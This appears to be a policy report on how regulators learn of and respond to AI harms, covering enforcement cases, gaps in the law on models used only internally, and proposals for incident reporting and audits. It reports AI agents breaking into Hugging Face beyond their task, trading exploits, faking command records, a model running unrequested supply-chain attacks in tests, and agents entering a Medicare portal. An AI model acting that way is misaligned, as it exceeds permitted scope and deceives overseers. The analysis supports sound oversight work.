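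According to CEPS, authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated DeepSeek, and the episode shows how hard it is to enforce rules against a foreign developer. Another Italian case is more encouraging. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. It closed the case around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. DeepSeek was willing to make this small, easy change to its product even though it had denied being subject to European privacy law.

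### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women and children to undress them. Grok often posted the results as public replies, where the victims, other users and journalists could see them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

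Many authorities responded at about the same time:

| Date in January 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacts X |
| 9 | X limits image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 | X says it will stop Grok editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users |
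| 16 | California's attorney general orders xAI, Grok's developer, to stop producing the images |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act |

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes the Commission's investigation of X. The Commission used the Digital Services Act because X was already a very large platform under that law. The AI Act was of little help because it did not ban such images, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

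The regulators' influence on X's changes is hard to separate from that of politicians, journalists and users, who were all complaining at the same time. X made its first, partial change after Ofcom contacted it but before Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and announced the wider restriction two days after that investigation began. Companies can also act without a regulator's intervention, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia were the most direct pressure, and both countries restored access after X gave them assurances.

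The changes were also incomplete. When Reuters journalists tested Grok in early February, it still produced sexualised images from most of their first prompts, even when told that the person in the photograph had not consented. Before closing its case, a regulator therefore needed to repeat the test in the chatbot as well as in public replies on X, rather than rely on X's announcement of a restriction.

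### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learnt of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. A parliamentary hearing covered the incident on 6 October.

The government apparently did not know about the intrusion until it received OpenAI's message. Web servers normally log their visitors, so the portal's records may well have contained a trace of it. But an agent collecting statistics can resemble any other automated visitor, and officials would have needed a reason to check the logs. OpenAI had better evidence because it could connect the visit with the agent's task and working text.

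People could be questioned in public at the hearing, which the confidential reports to the AI Office and California do not allow. Public questioning helps establish who knew what and when, but it cannot prevent another agent from entering another portal unless the company or the government makes changes afterward.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The New York Post had reported the inquiry first. According to Axios, it began before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the FTC had been investigating for at least ten weeks before the public knew, and the break-in cannot have prompted the inquiry.

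The FTC has two main ways to investigate AI companies. It can look into a suspected unfair or deceptive practice under section 5 of the FTC Act. It can also use section 6(b) to order companies to answer questions for a study, without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used 6(b) to question seven companies about the effects of companion chatbots on children. An industry-wide inquiry looks more like a 6(b) study, but the agency can use what it learns to bring a case later.

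The inquiry may have started with a complaint, a news story or the agency's own research, so it provides little evidence about which signals prompt American regulators to act.

### Which signals led to action?

Each delay in the table runs from the first public sign of a problem to the first formal step, unless the table gives a different start or end point.

| Case | First signal | Who noticed it | Delay | Power used | Result so far |
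|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing training summaries, EU | No summary published | AI Office | 22 days from the start of its powers | AI Act, Article 91 | Companies had to explain themselves |
| Agents' break-ins, EU | Attack on Hugging Face | The victim | 39 days to the security questions, 113 to questions about incidents | AI Act, Article 91 | Replies under review; proceedings reportedly planned |
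| ChatGPT, Italy | Leaked conversation titles | Users | 10 days | GDPR temporary ban | Product changed in 29 days; court annulled the later fine |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Privacy policy | Consumer groups | 10 days from R1's release | GDPR temporary ban | App restricted; weights still available |
| Grok, several countries | Images posted on X | Victims and other users | About two weeks to the first national block | Blocking orders, online safety laws | Feature restricted, incompletely |
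| Medicare portal, Australia | Agent's access to the portal | OpenAI | 84 days from the access to the notice, 110 to the hearing | Parliamentary hearing | Apology |
| AI developers, US | Not public | Not public | Unknown | Not public | Inquiry continuing |

Complaints and visible failures prompted most of the regulators' actions. None of these cases is known to have begun with a regulator's own test of a model. The AI Office found the missing summaries itself, but checking for a document takes far less skill than finding a dangerous capability. The table leaves out any problems that regulators fixed quietly, so they may find more than these cases suggest. However, given Virkkunen's remark about learning from the press, the AI Office probably does not find many agent incidents first.

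Companies changed their products fastest when regulators could cut off access immediately. OpenAI and X both stood to lose users, and both could regain access by meeting fairly clear conditions. The Italian order against ChatGPT is the best evidence that a regulator caused a change, because the Garante published its demands and OpenAI met them before returning. A request for information puts much less pressure on a company, but it can lead to a stronger measure, and the AI Office has had its powers for only a few months.

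A temporary ban also disrupts users who have no complaint about the service. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks, which was tolerable for a five-month-old chatbot. If hospitals and banks had relied on the model for their daily work, the Garante would have needed a stronger case or a narrower order.

### Oversight after the harm

Critics of this kind of oversight object that regulators act after somebody has been hurt. How much the delay matters depends on the type of harm. When a product does damage steadily, each day of delay adds roughly another day's damage. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 270,000 sexualised images a day. At that rate, acting a week sooner could have prevented about 1.9 million of them. Acting late was still worthwhile because it prevented further images. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the damage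 could come from a single event, and a fine the following year would not help the victims.

However, visible harm gives a regulator facts that a court can examine, and it gives politicians a reason to support unpopular action. The Grok scandal led to investigations and to a new EU ban on AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented, which applies from 2 December 2026. Political support matters to the AI Office because its most important targets are American. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July, according to The Next Web. The Commission could more easily defend a penalty for an attack on a European company than one for an inadequate risk assessment that had hurt nobody.

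But visible harm does not always give regulators legal grounds to act. It was publicly known that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, yet California concluded that its reporting rules did not apply. The AI Office, by contrast, had legal grounds to ask about missing training summaries although nobody had shown any injury. A regulator's ability to act depends on whether the law imposes a duty that a developer can breach before anyone gets hurt, and whether an outsider can detect the breach.

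The EU's risk-assessment duty meets the first of these conditions. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address. Outsiders will find a breach of that duty much harder to detect than a missing summary. Martino Lena argues that the Office is enforcing rules whose key terms the providers partly define themselves. For example, when OpenAI tested Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower risk for an equally capable model.

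She proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgments and require them to explain each one. The Office could then compare companies and notice outliers more easily. It would still need its power to run tests, because the list and explanations would not show which company had judged correctly.

The open letter that Uuk describes goes further and urges EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, using every available step from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. That would fit what happened in Italy, where a temporary order led to changes in ChatGPT and the fine did not last. The Commission could begin by evaluating a released model, using the replies it already has to decide what to test. It would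 then have its own evidence before the next incident, at least for the models it can reach.

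## Models used only inside the company or released to a few

If a European customer can buy a model, the AI Office can demand access to it and test it. When a developer keeps a model for its own staff or releases it to only a few customers, officials may not know it exists, and it is unclear whether the law lets them demand access.

Kwon and Casper trace this weakness to product safety law, which shaped the basic design of frontier AI laws. A kettle poses no danger to the public until it is sold, but an AI developer can use a model for serious work for months before selling it, and may never sell it.

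### Four models that outsiders could not examine

OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023, according to Stix and colleagues, who cite OpenAI's documents. They also cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

Developers restricted or cancelled at least three releases in 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected outside users. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. That model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves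 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Model | Who had access | What other outsiders lacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, for six months before March 2023 | OpenAI | Complaints, public tests and a price |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Users whom Anthropic selected; the research group METR, which tested an early version | Complaints from the general public, and any way to repeat METR's tests |
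| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, from September 2026 | A small group of testers; the UK AI Security Institute before release | A way to measure these capabilities, because the version on sale refuses advanced cyber requests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | OpenAI | A product to test, and the internal test results behind the decision |

Testers with special access can learn things that customers can't. The UK institute tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches a target through software it relies on) against targets outside its task, without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In OpenAI's own test, Astra had done better than Sol and never exceeded its authorised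 scope. The tests differed, so both results could be right, but an overseer with only OpenAI's result would have thought Astra clearly the safer model.

A six-month delay before release hides more progress now than it did in 2023. One common measure of a model is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, cites research that found this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at roughly four months. If a developer's internal model is six months ahead of its product, it can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the product can at the older rate (2^(6/7)), and 2.8 times as long at the newer one (2^(6/4)). These figures are only estimates, because nobody outside the companies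 knows how far ahead their internal models are.

### Three gaps in the law

The first gap Kwon and Casper identify is unclear scope. A law may exempt research without defining when research turns into ordinary work. An agent that writes code for the next model does both, so a developer can plausibly describe its work as either. A law may also define deployment as release, or let developers set their own standards. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, for example, define their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. They could classify a model used only by staff as lower-risk and give it weaker safeguards, though this wouldn't exempt them from the AI Act.

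The second gap is that many laws call for assessments at fixed points, while an internal system can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, although no single change looked important. Suppose a developer reassesses a model only after a change that improves its performance by at least 10%. Twenty successive improvements of 2% would raise its performance by 49% without triggering a reassessment, unless the developer compared each version with the last one it had assessed.

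The EU's Code handles this problem better than fixed dates would. It requires an updated model report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model has access to more tools or more computing power during use. But the developer judges whether a change is material. California and New York combine fixed dates with similar discretion, because a developer's published framework sets the criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. A developer may also have no obvious moment to assess an internal model, because staff may start by experimenting with it and come to depend on it without anyone deciding to deploy it.

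The third gap is the regulator's lack of information. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company's activity, then demands documents, judges whether the company has complied, and enforces the law. With an internal model, the regulator may be unable to take the first step. Many duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. To show that a secret model exceeds that threshold, the regulator needs the training records, but it can compel the company to hand them over only if the law covers the model.

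The fewest people can observe a company's models when the company sells nothing. Stix and colleagues point to Safe Superintelligence, whose stated plan is to build only one product, a safe superintelligence. If it follows that plan, it will probably never release its earlier models. OpenAI and Anthropic are easier for a regulator to approach because they sell models and talk publicly about their internal ones, so the regulator knows which companies to ask, even if it does not know which systems to ask about.

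New York will require large developers to register, which California does not, but registration won't identify the models they run in-house. In the EU, the AI Office receives a developer's safety framework, which the Code describes as "high-level". The detailed model reports depend on the developer placing a model on the market, so whether the Office receives one for an internal model depends on whether that model counts as being on the market.

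### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

Pistillo works at Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies AI deception, and his memorandum had not yet been peer reviewed. He calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, though he thinks most of the text favours the view that it does.

Suppose a developer in San Francisco lets engineers in its Dublin office use an unreleased coding agent. The EU AI Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", and the agent fits this wording well. Even if the agent runs only in San Francisco, sending its research results to Dublin might be enough for the Act to apply, because it also covers systems whose output people use in the EU. If neither the agent nor its output reaches the EU, these provisions do not apply.

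That argument covers the agent as an AI system, but the Act's main duties for frontier AI apply to general-purpose models. The Act covers those models only once a provider has placed them on the market. Pistillo argues that internal use can meet this condition, citing Recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". An agent is a model with tools and permissions added, so almost any useful internal deployment would qualify. Kwon and Casper accept this argument and conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies.

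However, Recital 97 also contains an exception. The duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes the exception in a footnote but does not answer it, and Kwon and Casper do not discuss it.

The exception applies only if both conditions hold. A model that ranks employees for dismissal affects their rights, and an agent that writes most of the code behind a paid product is hard to call inessential to that product. The exception is most plausible for a model that only runs experiments for the next generation of models. The developer could argue that none of its current products depends on those experiments, but a regulator could reply that the next model is a future product. Research on new models is also the internal use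 that worries Kwon and Casper most, because it determines what the company can release later.

Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but cannot override its articles, so neither part of Recital 97 settles the question. Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act excluded general-purpose models used internally, it would still apply to narrower and usually less capable internal systems, an odd result for a law about risk. This argument has some force, but lawmakers chose different triggers for systems and models, and a court might decide they did so deliberately.

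A developer could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. A model used for both research and answering customers' emails does not qualify. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that a company builds only to design better models, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research but defines neither.

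Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production counts as product-oriented. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study it in a controlled setting, but not a model used to make a company's chips run its AI more efficiently.

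The analogy with chemicals is useful but incomplete, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider does pure science on an enormous scale. The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A developer could cite it to argue that its search for new training methods is science, even if a product uses one of them a year later. The word "sole" would still weaken that argument if the developer had planned the product from the start.

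Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model enters service, but if Pistillo is right that internal use counts as service, the exemption ends when that use begins. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also support coverage, since according to Pistillo they give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. In 2026, however, the Commission told MLex only that internal use might count. The Act probably covers an internal agent as a system when staff in the EU use it. It likely also covers the underlying model if the agent helps to run a product, but this is much less certain if the agent is used only in research.

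If the Act covers an internal model, a developer that has signed the Code must assess the model's systemic risks, including its ability to automate AI research. The developer may then use the model only if it judges those risks acceptable.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The law does not define "extensively", so a developer could choose whichever measure suited it, such as the number of employees using a model or the computing power used. These measures can rank the same uses differently. Fifty engineers who each ask a model a few questions a day outnumber one engineer who leaves a thousand copies of another model running all night, but they use less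 computing power.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, after Kwon and Casper had published their analysis, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that the amended law keeps the same phrase. New York may be able to clarify the phrase more easily because the state's new AI office has the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets out that power in its own section.

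Every quarter, large developers must also send each state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model might get around the company's oversight. If these laws had applied to GPT-4, its six months inside OpenAI would have included two reporting dates. Each state could have received summaries covering the model before the public knew what it could do, but would have had no test data to check them against.

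An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments for models used internally, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

The $500 million revenue threshold in both states exempts small firms, but also any well-funded company that trains a very capable model and sells nothing. Such a company would probably not have to publish a framework or send summaries, although it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

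### Bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, and the main proposals treat internal models very differently. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and ban deployment by companies that refuse to take part. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not affect a company that never releases a model.

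The bill would provide some means of enforcement against systems used only inside a company, though Kwon and Casper state in a table that it would provide none. Anyone who builds a large enough system for use in commerce would have to take part, even if they have only taken steps to start training it. Those who don't would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, whether or not they release anything. A developer could argue that a purely internal system is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but the bigger obstacle is that the department might never find out about the system, as Kwon and Casper point out elsewhere in their paper.

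The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, also ties deployment to release but covers internal use separately. Large developers would have to register before developing or operating a frontier model, and would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Independent assessors would examine how the largest companies use frontier models internally. The bill counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

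The registration duty would still not cover a company that sells nothing, because it applies only to large developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years. The bill's sponsors are rewriting it, mainly to keep stricter state laws in force. They had not released a new full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

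The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill would probably not have covered that breach, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

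Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government ask a judge to block a model's "release or use". The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. An internal model could qualify, but a regulator would need very good information to prove that the danger was imminent. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which describes the draft, also reports that the federal government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The government can therefore already stop a model in some circumstances, even without a law written for that purpose.

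### When internal systems leave traces

The Hugging Face breach and the posts on the German wiki are exceptions to Kwon and Casper's claim that internal deployment generates no outside signals. In both cases, OpenAI's agents reached someone else's computer and left a record there. However, only the breach is known to have involved an unreleased model.

Many serious failures would never reach a computer outside the company. For example, OpenAI's agents swapped exploits on an internal message board. A model that quietly weakened the tests for its successor would damage only the company's own code. Outsiders might see the effects after the successor's release, but they would have trouble tracing them to the earlier model.

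Internal use produces no independent signals while a system stays within the company's network. Outsiders learn about ordinary use mostly from the company, through figures such as Anthropic's for the share of code that Claude writes. These figures are useful, but the company chooses which ones to publish and when. The evidence that does appear outside the company is also skewed, because it comes from agents that could reach the internet. A regulator that relied on it would learn a lot about break-ins but almost nothing about sabotage inside the company.

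### Why developers keep models back

A developer may have good safety reasons to withhold a model. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, releasing it to everyone would also make it available to criminals. Giving it first to a few testers or defenders allows time to fix the flaws and improve the safeguards. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 but did not release it until early 2024. Stix and colleagues commend that delay as cautious because OpenAI used the time for safety research.

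Keeping a model inside the company does not protect it from theft. Kwon and Casper point out that the best internal model is an obvious target for spies. To protect it, a company may need to isolate computers from the internet, restrict who can use the model and watch for disloyal staff. These measures cost money and slow research, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to skimp on them. And because the model isn't for sale, it has no customers who might demand better security.

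Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a model in-house. The model speeds up their own research without helping competitors with theirs or giving them answers to study. Stix and colleagues argue that companies may eventually earn much less from selling models than they gain from using them privately, and that they may then release less.

They made this forecast in April 2025 and acknowledged that they had little public evidence for it. The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic still sell very capable models, and Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously, but in 2026 both companies restricted access to some of their strongest capabilities, mostly citing safety. Such restrictions can also keep those capabilities from rivals, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much safety and competitive advantage each mattered.

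### Do release duties encourage secrecy?

Duties that begin at release could give developers a reason to delay releasing a model. A company that sells a model in California or the EU has to file reports and faces possible fines and public scrutiny, while its duties are lighter or uncertain if it only uses the model internally. It has to weigh these burdens against the income it would lose by waiting.

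For a leading model, the lost income is probably much larger than the cost of paperwork such as a transparency report. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. If a new model added only 5% to that, a week's delay would cost about $64 million. The possibility of a large EU fine could be a stronger reason to withhold a model, especially for a company that doubts the model would comply. The incentive would also be stronger for a specialised model with few potential customers, because the company would lose little by withholding it.

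The known delays do not show that laws cause developers to hold models back. OpenAI held back GPT-4 and finished Voice Engine before the AI Act or SB 53 existed. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in internal tests, which a careful company might do under any law. A developer that delayed a release to avoid legal duties would be unlikely to admit it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it never happens. A better test would compare the time between first internal use and release for models finished before and after a law took effect, but developers have not published enough of these dates to make the comparison.

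Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to restrict a model's release by applying similar duties to internal use, or accidentally increase it by writing exceptions. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let a developer postpone its public report on a model that it deploys under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, though the developer would still have to send the report to the Commerce Department.

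A second exception in the bill goes further. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it would not count as deployment, so no transparency report would be due. This is sensible for a short test before release, but a developer could give a model to fifty companies, call the arrangement an evaluation and leave it in place for a year.

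## Obtaining information that deployment does not produce

When only a developer's staff use a model, an overseer has to either make the company hand over information or place independent people inside it. Researchers and officials proposed many ways to do this in 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI began trying some of them.

### Registration, and duties that follow a model's work

Registration gives a regulator little more than a developer's name and contact details, but the regulator needs these before it can ask the developer anything. Registering takes a company a few hours. It misses developers that fall below the revenue threshold or don't register. Officials could check the register against the customer lists of companies that rent out computing power. In a 2023 paper for the research organisation GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government should ensure these companies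 verify their customers' identities. Checking customer lists would miss a developer with its own data centre, though one that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide.

A law also has to specify when a developer's duties begin. Most current duties begin at release or above a threshold of computing power, but a law could instead apply them once a model starts doing certain kinds of work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition that would suit this purpose. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model performs "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's own research, development or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. The usual definition covers only systems that nobody outside the company can use, but this one would include Claude even though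 Anthropic also sells it.

An auditor could check a developer's answer by sampling its code history, which normally records who or what made each change. The developer would have to keep an inventory of where its models work. The definition is weakest for trivial tasks, since an agent that corrects a typo in training code has technically performed a privileged task. A law would need to set a minimum amount of privileged work, and developers would then argue about whether they had reached it.

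### A regular report on internal use

Charnock and colleagues' main proposal is a report under four headings, which a developer would update every 90 days or after a significant change in internal use, whichever came first. The fixed deadline accounts for gradual improvement, because twenty upgrades that each seemed too minor to report would still appear together in the next update.

| Heading | Examples of what the developer would disclose | What the developer might fear |
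|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to its products; scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing that internal models use | Rivals learn of a new model early and speed up their own work |
| Usage | The tasks models do; how long they run without a person steering them; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Rivals learn its methods; the public objects to how little people supervise |
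| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to get past the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to alarming behaviour | Embarrassment over weak internal rules |

For most of these fears, Charnock and colleagues recommend a short public summary and a fuller confidential version for regulators or trusted outside experts. This protects trade secrets reasonably well but does less to prevent embarrassment, because a regulator may also dislike what it reads. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a company under pressure to disclose might examine itself less closely so that it has nothing bad to report.

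A developer unwilling to disclose everything could begin with four items considered valuable and easy to disclose: the behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, the ways its internal models outperform its products, its safeguards, and the share of training-pipeline changes that an expert reviews. The last is probably the most useful to an overseer because it is a number that an auditor can compare with the company's records.

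The sample below is part of such a report for Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company stated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic published the figure for merged code in June, and the remaining entries come secondhand from Charnock and colleagues.

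| Heading | What Anthropic or its testers have published | What these figures leave undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Detailed test results for Claude Mythos Preview before release, with a large jump in hacking ability | How far the best internal model is ahead of the products now; its share of internal computing |
| Usage | Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026 and led 26% of AI research and development in August; staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview | The share of training-pipeline changes that an expert reviewed; how long Claude works unsupervised |
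| Safety mitigations | An outside tester attacked part of the company's monitoring for three weeks and found several new weaknesses | Whether Anthropic has fixed them all; how much internal use the monitoring covers |
| Governance | Anthropic ran 24 hours of alignment tests before staff could use Mythos Preview widely | Which uses it prohibits; roughly how many staff have access |

Anthropic may have given some of the missing answers to California in confidence or included them in one of its longer risk reports. But the published figures cover different models and months, so a reader can't combine them to describe the company at any one time. The most important missing figure is the share of Claude's changes that experts review. If Claude wrote 8,000 of the changes Anthropic merged in a month, expert review of 95% of them would leave 400 unchecked, while review of half would leave 4,000.

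Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify such a report, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a false statement stays on the record. This argument is persuasive for facts but less so for judgments, since a company can reach a convenient conclusion from weak evidence without lying. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Among other problems, METR thought a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and framing. The fourfold productivity figure deserves similar caution if it rests on employees' own estimates. A regulator that only filed the February report would not have noticed the weak argument, so regular reports need expert readers.

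### Near misses, records and marks

GovAI's brief of September 2026 makes seven recommendations for incident reporting. The right-hand column applies each of them to a case from that summer.

| Recommendation | Where it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Report near misses | OpenAI's staff found agents swapping exploits on an internal message board before the Hugging Face breach |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The breach began in a test, so it was unclear which laws applied |
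| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI invited outside investigators but could have refused them |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Outsiders took three months to trace the posts on DseWiki |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI erased the first message board while fixing its systems |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters published the story |
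| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Agents had a new message board about two days after OpenAI erased the old one |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists preventing a repeat of past harms as one use of incident reports, and reports of near misses can serve that purpose just as well as reports of injuries. The dates of the breach also show the limits of near-miss reporting. OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July, and the attack on Hugging Face intensified on 11 July. Even with a 72-hour reporting deadline, a regulator would have had only about three days to read the report, understand it and intervene before the attack intensified. The report probably would not have stopped the attack, but other developers could have checked whether their own agents were misusing shared tools.

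The hardest part of a near-miss rule is deciding what counts as a near miss. A developer with millions of agents may block thousands of forbidden actions a day, and reporting each one would make the important ones hard to find. A workable rule might require a report whenever an agent gets past at least one safeguard meant to contain it. An auditor could then check the reports against the developer's security logs.

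Companies would also report more readily if an honest report didn't automatically bring a penalty. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drew on lessons from other sectors to argue for combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. A safe harbour for AI developers should not cover recklessness or the harm itself, or companies would use a prompt report to escape liability.

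Preserving records is cheap by comparison. A transcript of five million tokens is about 20 megabytes of text, so 50,000 of them would fit on a one-terabyte drive. Protecting customers' private data and any hacking methods in the transcripts would cost more. Records fail as evidence if agents can alter them. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (October 2026), METR recommended treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. At a minimum, developers should store the logs where agents can't write to them.

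Developers could help outsiders identify the agents they encounter online by marking the agents' traffic. Each web request would carry a cryptographic signature that a website's owner could verify. The DseWiki moderator would then have known in June whom to contact. A valid signature would be much better evidence than an agent's claim to be Claude, but little could be concluded from a missing one, because an agent that escapes its normal environment may no longer send its requests through the signing system. In the Hugging Face breach, agents worked partly from a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Developers may also resist marking if websites start to block marked agents.

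Employees can reveal problems that no reporting form covers. California law protects whistleblowers, and the AI Office has a tool for reporting anonymously. These channels cost little to run, and a regulator can verify a tip by demanding documents. But if only eight engineers know about a failure, a detailed tip narrows the search for its source to those eight. To protect the source, a careful regulator would request a broad set of records that includes the relevant ones.

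### Six days inside OpenAI

The breach of Hugging Face provided the best test so far of what investigators can achieve when a company voluntarily gives them access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

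They agreed seven questions with OpenAI in advance:

| Question | What they found |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What were the agents told? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using one specified flaw and nothing else |
| What happened, in order? | Agents built the board on 8 July, found Hugging Face passwords or keys on 10 July and broke in on 11 July |
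| What were they thinking? | They knew the attack was out of scope, but wanted to help the group find ways to cheat |
| Did they hide their actions? | About 7% of transcripts contained faked records of commands, all of them small tests |
| Did they work together? | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes; its authors estimate that 30–40% of tasks were impossible as set, which pushed agents towards cheating |

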